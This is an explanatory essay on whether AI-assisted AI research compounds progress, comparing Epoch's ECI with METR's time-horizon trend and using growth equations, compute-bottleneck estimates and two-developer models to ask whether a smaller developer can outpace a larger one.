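# Compounding AI Progress and Whether a Small Developer Can Outpace a Larger One

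## Linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential progress

AI developers use their models in their own research, to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. A better model can therefore help produce its successor sooner, so progress may compound, as savings do when interest earns interest. It is less clear how compounding affects competition. If two developers both use AI to build AI, and one has a tenth of the other's resources, the smaller one could catch up, provided that a capable model and a few good ideas can make up for the difference. The larger one could also pull further ahead, because it has ten times the resources to put into building each new model.

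A developer with "a tenth of the resources" could be short of people, computing power (compute) or money, and a shortage of one doesn't always mean a shortage of the others. The compute a dollar buys increases over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. But the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer on a fixed budget would fall behind by a factor of more than three every year. AI probably relieves a shortage of people most directly, since it can do some of the work that people would do. A shortage of compute is harder to get around, because AI systems that do research run on chips and need more chips to test their ideas. The compute for these tests is called experiment compute, as distinct from the compute for final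 training runs or for serving users.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute generally gives a more capable model. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. An innovation's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed. Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, illustrates this by plotting capability against compute as a line that shifts to the left with each innovation. A developer's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers it has gained since some reference date.

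Suppose the larger developer trains with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the smaller with 10<sup>25</sup>. Over a year the larger one finds improvements worth a multiplier of 2, and the smaller one, with better ideas, a multiplier of 4. Their effective compute is then 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the tenfold gap has become fivefold. To draw level, the smaller developer would need a multiplier ten times its rival's. It would also have to keep its methods secret, because once both developers use the same methods the gap is tenfold again. (This arithmetic treats a multiplier as equal at every scale. Some innovations save more in larger training runs, which favours the larger developer.)

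### Three shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. In superexponential growth, the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If a quantity doubled in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and the doubling time kept halving, it would double infinitely many times within two years. The pattern has to break before then, but the early part of such a curve is possible, and people who worry about AI research speeding itself up have that part in mind.

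Whether progress is linear, exponential or faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. For example, if a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. This matters little for quantities with a natural unit, such as dollars or FLOP, but AI capability has no natural unit, so arguments about the shape of its growth depend mostly on the choice of scale.

### One set of models, two curves

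Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single capability score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise every year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

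So for much the same models, one curve is linear and the other exponential. The reason lies in how the two measures work.

ECI rests on item response theory, the statistics behind many school and IQ tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A computer fits all the C's, D's and α's together from a large table of models' benchmark scores. The scale of the published numbers is a convention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but GPT-5 was at 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

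Because ECI uses a logistic curve to relate capability to benchmark scores, it is in effect a logarithmic scale. With α set to 1, each one-unit gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by about 2.7, which raises its success rate from 27% to 50%, then to 73%, then to 88%. A straight line on ECI therefore means that the odds of success are multiplying at a steady rate.

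For the time horizon, METR starts from tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite had 228 of them, mostly in software engineering. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure, several engineers attempt each task against the clock (typically about four attempts per task), and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's "human time". For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid successes, and an expert's figure had to do. Each AI then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success p on a task of length t. In a version with one slope β for all models, which Nguyen and Fithian take as their baseline, the curve is

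$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where α now stands for the ability of the AI. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Ability sits in the exponent. If it rises in a straight line, the horizon must rise exponentially, as a matter of algebra. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities from their own, better-fitting model and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's plot on its logarithmic axis. Lewis makes the same point about the two famous graphs, which in his view show one picture with a transformed vertical axis.

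Results from a single benchmark, WeirdML, show linear or exponential progress depending on the measure. Epoch AI used much the same method as for ECI to build an index from the benchmark's second version, and that index rises in a straight line. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML results into hours of human work, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take a person. It finds that this time horizon doubles every 4.8 months, rising from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

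The time horizon is still not arbitrary, because human time has been found to predict difficulty for an AI, and over most of the range it does so well. However, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Longer tasks might also have flat or steep stretches. The trend, a doubling every few months, is also more reliable than any specific level, such as 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

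### Why exponential inputs can give a straight line

The inputs to AI progress have been growing exponentially. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and the best guess in an Epoch AI newsletter piece is that algorithmic progress adds a further factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Together they would multiply effective compute by about 50 a year, or 1.7 factors of ten. If ECI rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, exponential growth in inputs produces a linear rise in ECI. A rise of 14 points a year would then mean roughly 8 points per tenfold increase, so each point would take about a third more effective compute than the one before.

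That conversion is very rough. Using the ends of the newsletter's interval gives 14 or 6 points instead of 8. Individual models also vary widely around the average. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used about 125 times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released six months earlier, but scores 8 points higher. Either DeepSeek had much larger multipliers or extra compute improved xAI's model less than the average suggests, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

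Still, this logic implies that AI could already be helping to build AI even if the ECI line is straight, because compounding at a constant rate produces a straight line. Without any feedback, investors could produce the same line by multiplying their spending by the same factor every year, and training costs have been growing 3.5-fold annually. Evidence of feedback would have to come from a change of pace, meaning a steeper slope on ECI or a shorter doubling time for the time horizon. A model that adds more hours to the horizon than its predecessor did is not evidence of such a change, since any exponential trend produces growing gains.

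The doubling time seems to have shrunk. METR (2026), which introduced the 1.1 suite in January, reported 196.5 days for the whole series and 130.8 days for the period since 2023. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, comes from a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the latest drop.

### The disputed acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI has tested more than once whether the pace of progress changed. Its earlier analysis took the 17 record-setters among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and compared how well one straight line and two joined lines fitted their ECI scores. Two lines fitted better, with the best break on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Resampling the data showed that the speedup could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold and that the break could have come as early as March 2023. The analysis did not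 compare the two joined lines with a smooth exponential.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a harder test. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and the WeirdML index. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored it mainly on how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On the first three measures, the best predictor was two lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line predicted WeirdML best, but that index had only about a year of data from before reasoning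 models, so a change in trend would have been hard to detect.

For the question of compounding, the awkward part is that several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well. A one-off change in training methods should produce a kink and then a new straight line. AI research that speeds itself up should produce a slope that keeps on rising. The April 2026 test could not tell these apart. Epoch AI's later fit, on data to the start of September 2026, leans towards the kink: 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, 14 for reasoning models, and the 13 record-setters among the latter lie close to a straight line. The last of them was Claude Fable 5 in June, and nothing in the data from the next two months beat it. (On the pace inside one company, METR's estimate is a recent doubling at Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).)

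Lewis doubts that we can learn much about capability from the 2024 break. To say that progress sped up, we need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of "better", as every degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter". ECI gets its units by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same logistic curve, but people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If something about benchmark design changed in 2024, ECI and the time horizon could both have started rising faster without corroborating each other. Lewis seems right about what the data can prove, but the argument would be more persuasive with a specific account of what changed in the tests, since the models themselves changed in an obvious way at about that time.

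A simpler concern is that the measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models against those checks. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that horizons extrapolated from ECI at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Choosing what to research next also requires judgement, so the curves may overstate how much of AI research AI can take over.

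### A lead in months and a lead as a ratio

The choice of yardstick also affects what it means to be ahead. One can state a lead as a lag, the months between the leader reaching a capability and the follower matching it, or as a ratio between the two developers at a given moment. If both are on the same exponential curve, growing g-fold a year, a lag of L years corresponds to a ratio of

$$R = g^{L}$$

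A developer that stays six months behind the leader trails by a constant 7 points on ECI, which rises 14 points a year. On the time horizon, which grows tenfold a year, it trails by a constant factor of 3.2. When the leader is at 27 hours, the follower is at about 8.5, and a year later the figures would be about 270 and 85. The difference in hours grows tenfold over that year, which can make the leader appear to be pulling away even though the lag and the ratio have not changed.

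The same formula converts the tenfold gap of the opening example into time. If both developers use the same methods and their effective compute grows 50-fold a year, the smaller one reaches any given level about seven months after the larger. Across the range of guesses about algorithmic progress, the delay is between five and twelve months. A tenfold disadvantage in compute therefore causes a shorter delay than it might suggest, as long as the smaller developer can afford to keep multiplying its own compute at the same pace.

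When growth speeds up, the ratio between a leader's horizon and a follower's can grow even if the follower's lag in months shrinks. If the horizon's doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8 for both developers, a follower that stays six months behind goes from trailing by a factor of 3.2 to trailing by a factor of ten. To keep the ratio at 3.2, it would have to cut its lag to three months. If it cut its lag only to four months, the ratio would still rise to about 4.7.

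A lag depends only on when each developer reached a given score, so stretching or squeezing the vertical axis does not change it, and Lewis's objection does not apply. The lag can still differ between benchmarks. The objection does apply to a ratio of capabilities, which changes with the scale. Ratios are more meaningful for inputs such as training compute, which are measured in real units.

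## Growth models: when AI research speeds itself up

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveys the terms writers have used for this idea and finds that most never caught on, though Good's did.

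A better machine has a harder job than its predecessors, because they will already have found the easiest improvements. Good assumed that it would find the next improvement sooner, but if the job gets harder faster than the machines get better, progress slows down, even if machines do all the work. Economists weigh these two effects using a standard method they developed for human research. The method is simplest for one developer with a fixed stock of hardware, so that all progress comes from better software.

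### The growth equation

Let A stand for the level of a developer's software. If A doubles, the developer can do with its chips what would previously have taken twice as many. Let R stand for research input, such as the number of researchers at work. In the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 with whole economies in mind, the proportional growth rate of A is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

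where c is a constant. The exponent λ captures the parallelisation penalty, the loss from adding workers side by side instead of making each one faster. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they are only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.4, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given staff can achieve by about 24%.

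Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from the same equation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. (Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI improving AI.) They note that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more research.

With a fixed human staff, each doubling of A takes 2<sup>β</sup> times as long as the last, or about 1.3 times if β is 0.4. A developer that wants steady growth therefore has to keep hiring. Once growth is steady, R<sup>λ</sup> must be rising exactly as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is the return to research:

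$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. (The usual definition refers to cumulative input, but when input grows exponentially, the running total doubles as often as the yearly amount.)

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation, and absorbing the constant of proportionality into c, gives

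$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate is now $cA^{\lambda-\beta}$. If λ is greater than β (r > 1), this rate rises as the software improves, and growth is superexponential. If r = 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r < 1, the rate falls as the software improves, and growth is linear in the special case where β = λ + 1.

Each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the cases look like this:

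| Growth of A | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| Exponential | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| Slowing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 10 years |
| Linear | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | about 510 years |

In the superexponential case, A would become infinite in under four years, so r would have to fall before then. The straight line on ECI corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, so linear growth in A is much slower than that trend.

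The amount of hardware is part of c. At the same software level, a developer with a tenth of the chips runs a tenth as many AI researchers, so if λ is 0.6, its software improves about a quarter as fast.

Whether growth speeds up depends only on r, but how sharply depends on λ as well. The worked examples in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research non-profit Forethought, leave out the parallelisation penalty, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With r = 3, each doubling then takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and under 8 days. If λ is 0.6 and r is still 3, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and the second takes 23 days.

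Progress can also start very fast and then slow down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to the yearly gain from software, hardware and spending combined at the time of its report.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe r in a fully automated AI company, so Forethought estimates it from human research, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, an analysis by Epoch AI gives a central estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic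 puzzles called satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives 4.

These figures mostly cover the efficiency of one algorithm at a time. Forethought raises them by up to a factor of two to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It allows perhaps another factor of two for entirely new capabilities, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers this to between about 0.5 and 2, because compute grew throughout the period the data covers but is fixed in the scenario.

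That last range includes both a slowdown and a rapid acceleration. The upward adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements, and without them several of the fields would be close to 1. A deeper problem is that the method counts researchers and leaves out the compute they used. If growing compute produced some of the gains, dividing by the growth in researchers alone makes r too high. (Some gains may also have depended on ever larger training runs, which fixed hardware would rule out.)

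*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) counts compute as a research input alongside labour. Its figures for AI companies imply that research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on labour, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r, the return on research input, just under 1. If compute stops growing and only AI labour increases, r falls to a third of that, or about 0.3. On these numbers, automated research would slow down markedly. But the weights assume a particular relationship between compute and labour, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption.

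### Experiment compute as a second input

The model so far leaves out the compute that researchers need for testing their ideas. Suppose that research input depends on experiment compute K as well as labour L:

$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more labour can make up for less compute. At σ = 0, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. If σ is high, extra researchers can make up for the loss of many experiments by choosing and designing the rest better.

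If K is fixed, research input has a ceiling when σ is below 1 but not when σ is 1 or higher. Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and L grows without limit while K stays at 1. Research input can then at most double if σ is 0.5, and rise at most 16-fold if σ is 0.8. If σ is 1, it grows with the square root of labour.

With λ and β as before, better software speeds up research indefinitely under these conditions:

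- if σ > 1, when λ > β, as in the model without experiments
- if σ = 1, when (1 − γ)λ > β, which is harder to meet
- if σ < 1, only when β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find

The last condition is implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers would then produce accelerating progress without any AI. This is the compute-bottleneck argument. If σ is only slightly below 1, however, the ceiling can be high enough for a large temporary acceleration.

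For some time there was no good estimate of σ for AI research. Epoch AI pointed to other parts of the economy, including a study of manufacturing, where inputs often do not replace each other easily. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this objection at length. It is unclear how well evidence about a factory's machines and workers applies to a company that trains neural networks.

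Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations from four AI developers: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each observation, they estimated headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the amount of compute. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, its response to price changes reveals σ. As compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

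Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured compute in FLOP, which would remove the bottleneck. When they measured it in near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of the developer's training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10 from the same data. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

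Both answers come from the same spending decisions. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as buyers usually do when the cheaper good can replace the more expensive one. But training runs grew so much that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and companies that spend a growing share on something whose price is rising probably cannot replace it. So σ is high if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, and low if the experiments have to grow with the models.

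There are reasons to distrust both estimates. If FLOP were the right measure of compute, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it did. For the estimate near zero, Whitfill and Wu had only one press report of OpenAI's ratio of research compute to training compute, 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The nine economists, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

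### Ways around the bottleneck

Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of A halves the compute needed both for a useful experiment and for running an AI researcher, then K and L both grow in proportion to A. Research input does too, whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration goes back to λ > β. Forethought gives the example that if a model the size of GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run GPT-3-sized experiments. But this works only if experiments at that size remain informative. A developer that uses all its efficiency gains to train stronger models on the same hardware can't run any more experiments at the new frontier than it could at the old one.

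Small experiments can be informative about large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about how far this could go. In the scenario they considered, 30 AI copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments keeps growing at its usual pace, and the company has enough extra compute to run the copies.

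Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that there was already a queue of experiments waiting for compute. They still thought that AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times faster, with great uncertainty. If progress rises as a power of labour, a 2- to 20-fold speedup from 900 times the labour implies an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44. (This is only a rough reading, because the researchers were thinking of progress over several years, during which ideas would also get harder to find.)

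The researchers disagreed mostly about how much better the experiments could become. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone can get. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so picking more of those could matter a lot. Eliminating subtle mistakes, including well-run experiments on misguided questions, might save a great deal of compute. Fine-tuning and scaffolding already need little compute. But some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. One researcher cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which works on GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2.

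The sample is small, five people whom Forethought found through its professional contacts. Forethought expects their views to be most representative of researchers who think progress will be fairly quick. The interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models. The bottleneck the interviewees described from their daily work deserves more weight than the range of 2 to 20, which is a guess about a company unlike any that existed.

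Training takes time as well as compute. The largest runs last months, and a new generation of AI researchers cannot start work until its training ends. Forethought expects this to delay an acceleration more than prevent it, because a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain for a stronger model. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), estimates a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

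### Many copies of one model

Treating better software as more research input assumes that a thousand copies of a model contribute as much research as a thousand researchers. Copies have the same training and tend to have the same blind spots, so they may all pursue the same idea or miss the same error. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the growth equation, such duplication lowers λ. With β at 0.4, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

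There are several replies. Trammell considers today's lack of diversity a severe limitation but expects developers to overcome it eventually, because they can alter a neural network far more freely than a person's mind. They could fine-tune copies differently, or let them learn from different experience, until an AI team is more varied than a human one. Copies are also easier to coordinate, because they can start with the same knowledge of a project and share code and experiment logs without years of training. A company that hires more people eventually has to accept less able ones, while every new copy is as able as the original.

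Trammell's main objection is that some research has to happen in sequence, which would be true even for a perfectly varied team. A constant λ implies that a developer can reach any speed of progress by adding enough researchers. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test some improvements before they can start on others. Similarly, each step of an AI training run depends on the step before. This limits how much research can usefully happen in parallel at any given time, though better tools can raise the limit.

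If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate to a new constant level. An r above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that research will keep accelerating. Researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises.

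Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve came from a single run, and it does not show whether progress slowed because of duplicated effort or a shortage of easy ideas. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, which would come closer to measuring λ.

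### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

All of this concerns a company that has already automated its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is while people still do part of the work. They separate software efficiency from AI capability and trace the effect of one on the other in a circle: better algorithms make a more capable model, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs, such as staff and chips, if

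$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The term ε<sub>R,C</sub> is the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in capability C, and ε<sub>C,A</sub> is the percentage gain in capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. With this form, it is enough to measure how strongly research effort responds to a better model, without knowing the full relationship between people, AI and experiment compute. A compute bottleneck would show up as a weaker response.

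The nine economists quantify the condition using ECI as the measure of capability. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that ECI rises 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume it responds the same way to better algorithms. Each additional ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 15% for progress to accelerate by itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

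The actual gain is estimated at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that compounds at the estimated 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

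The 15% threshold changes little if algorithmic progress is faster than assumed. Epoch AI's higher guess, a factor of 10 a year, would raise r to about 2, but it would also mean that ECI had risen only about 3.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. The threshold would then be about 14%.

The 9% estimate is much weaker. The economists consider the fourfold figure very likely too high because it rests on employees' own impressions, and faster staff are only one part of research effort. Both points would lower the estimate. But the 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the figure for those points would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. The calibration is therefore compatible with feedback that was below the threshold on average but is now close to it. In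 a METR research note, two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if progress passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any compute, the total only halves. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in efficiency. The economists expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, so they think temporary "growth spurts" are likely. Progress could also accelerate in algorithm design and mathematics while messier abilities improve at the usual pace.

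The assumption of fixed hardware works in the opposite direction, because it leaves out revenue. A more capable model can earn more, and the company can use that money to pay for chips for training, experiments and more AI researchers. In the economists' full model, the strengths of these loops add up, so software feedback that is below the threshold on its own can still produce an acceleration when combined with revenue. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy with both kinds of feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors, growth in their simulation becomes infinite within six years. The financial loop already operates within individual companies, and its strength depends on how much each can sell or raise from investors, which varies widely.

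## Growth models with two competitors: what happens to a lead

The kind of growth determines what happens to a lead. This section puts two developers into the growth equation, with the larger one ahead at the start. In the linear and exponential cases, "small" means starting with a tenth of whatever is growing, such as effective compute. Once AI does the research, "small" means having a tenth of the chips.

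### Linear and exponential growth

Suppose the larger developer is at 100 and adds 10 a year, while the smaller is at 10 and adds 30. The smaller one catches up by 20 a year, so it closes the gap of 90 in four and a half years. Under linear growth, the larger developer's relative lead shrinks even if both add the same amount. If each adds 10 a year, they are at 200 and 110 after ten years, and the ratio between them has fallen from ten to less than two.

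Under exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio between the two never changes. To overtake, the smaller developer has to multiply by a larger factor every year. If it starts behind by a ratio R, and the yearly growth factors are g<sub>S</sub> for the smaller developer and g<sub>L</sub> for the larger, it draws level after

$$T = \frac{\log R}{\log (g_S/g_L)}$$

years. With a tenfold gap, a small developer growing 30-fold a year against 10-fold overtakes in about 2.1 years. At 12-fold against 10-fold, it needs about 12.6 years. By then the larger developer would have grown about four-trillion-fold, and the smaller one would have had to keep its slight edge the whole way, so in practice this is hardly catching up at all.

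A small developer can grow much faster than a large one for a while, because raising a budget from $10 million to $100 million is easier than raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion. But this advantage comes from being small, so it shrinks as the developer grows.

### Accelerating growth

Now let AI do all the research, with returns high enough for progress to accelerate (r > 1). Give both developers the same chips and the same λ and β, and start one of them L months behind. The follower then traces the leader's curve L months late, so the lag never changes. The ratio does. If the leader's curve would reach infinity in τ months, the follower's would reach it in τ + L, and solving the growth equation for both gives

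$$\frac{A_{\text{leader}}}{A_{\text{follower}}} = \left(1 + \frac{L}{\tau}\right)^{\frac{1}{\lambda-\beta}}$$

With λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and a first doubling that takes six months, the leader starts 46 months from infinity. A follower six months behind then fares as follows:

| Months left on the leader's curve | Leader's software, relative to its start | Leader's software, relative to the follower's |
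|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 27 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 860 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 27,500 | 32 |
| 3 | 880,000 | 243 |

Growth must eventually stop, and the level at which it stops determines how wide the gap gets. If software hit a limit at 860 times its starting level, the follower would never trail by more than a factor of 7.6 and would reach the limit six months after the leader. The value of the lead would depend on what the leader could do in those six months.

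The assumption of equal chips favored the smaller developer. If it has a tenth of the larger developer's chips and λ is 0.6, its constant c is about a quarter as large, so each step takes it about four times as long. If both start on the same day with the same software, the larger developer doubles its efficiency in 6 months and the smaller in 24, a lag of 1.5 years. Ten doublings take them 2.9 and 11.5 years, a lag of 8.6 years. The smaller developer therefore falls further behind in time as well as in the ratio of their efficiencies.

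When research is fully automated, the developer with more chips improves its software faster even if growth is only exponential (r = 1). With λ and β both at 0.5, if the larger developer's software improves tenfold a year, a rival with a tenth of the chips only doubles its own. A small developer does better relative to a larger one when returns are poor. If r is below 1, the ratio of their software levels settles at the ratio of their chips raised to the power r/(1 − r). For a tenfold difference in chips, the software ratio is 100 when r is two-thirds and 3.2 when r is one-third.

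When r is above 1, an earlier start might let the small developer stay ahead, but only if it gives a large lead. To improve as fast as a rival with ten times the chips, the small developer needs software that is already better by a factor of 10<sup>r/(r−1)</sup>, which is 1,000 if r is 1.5 and 32 if r is 3. With a larger lead it pulls away, and with a smaller one the rival eventually passes it.

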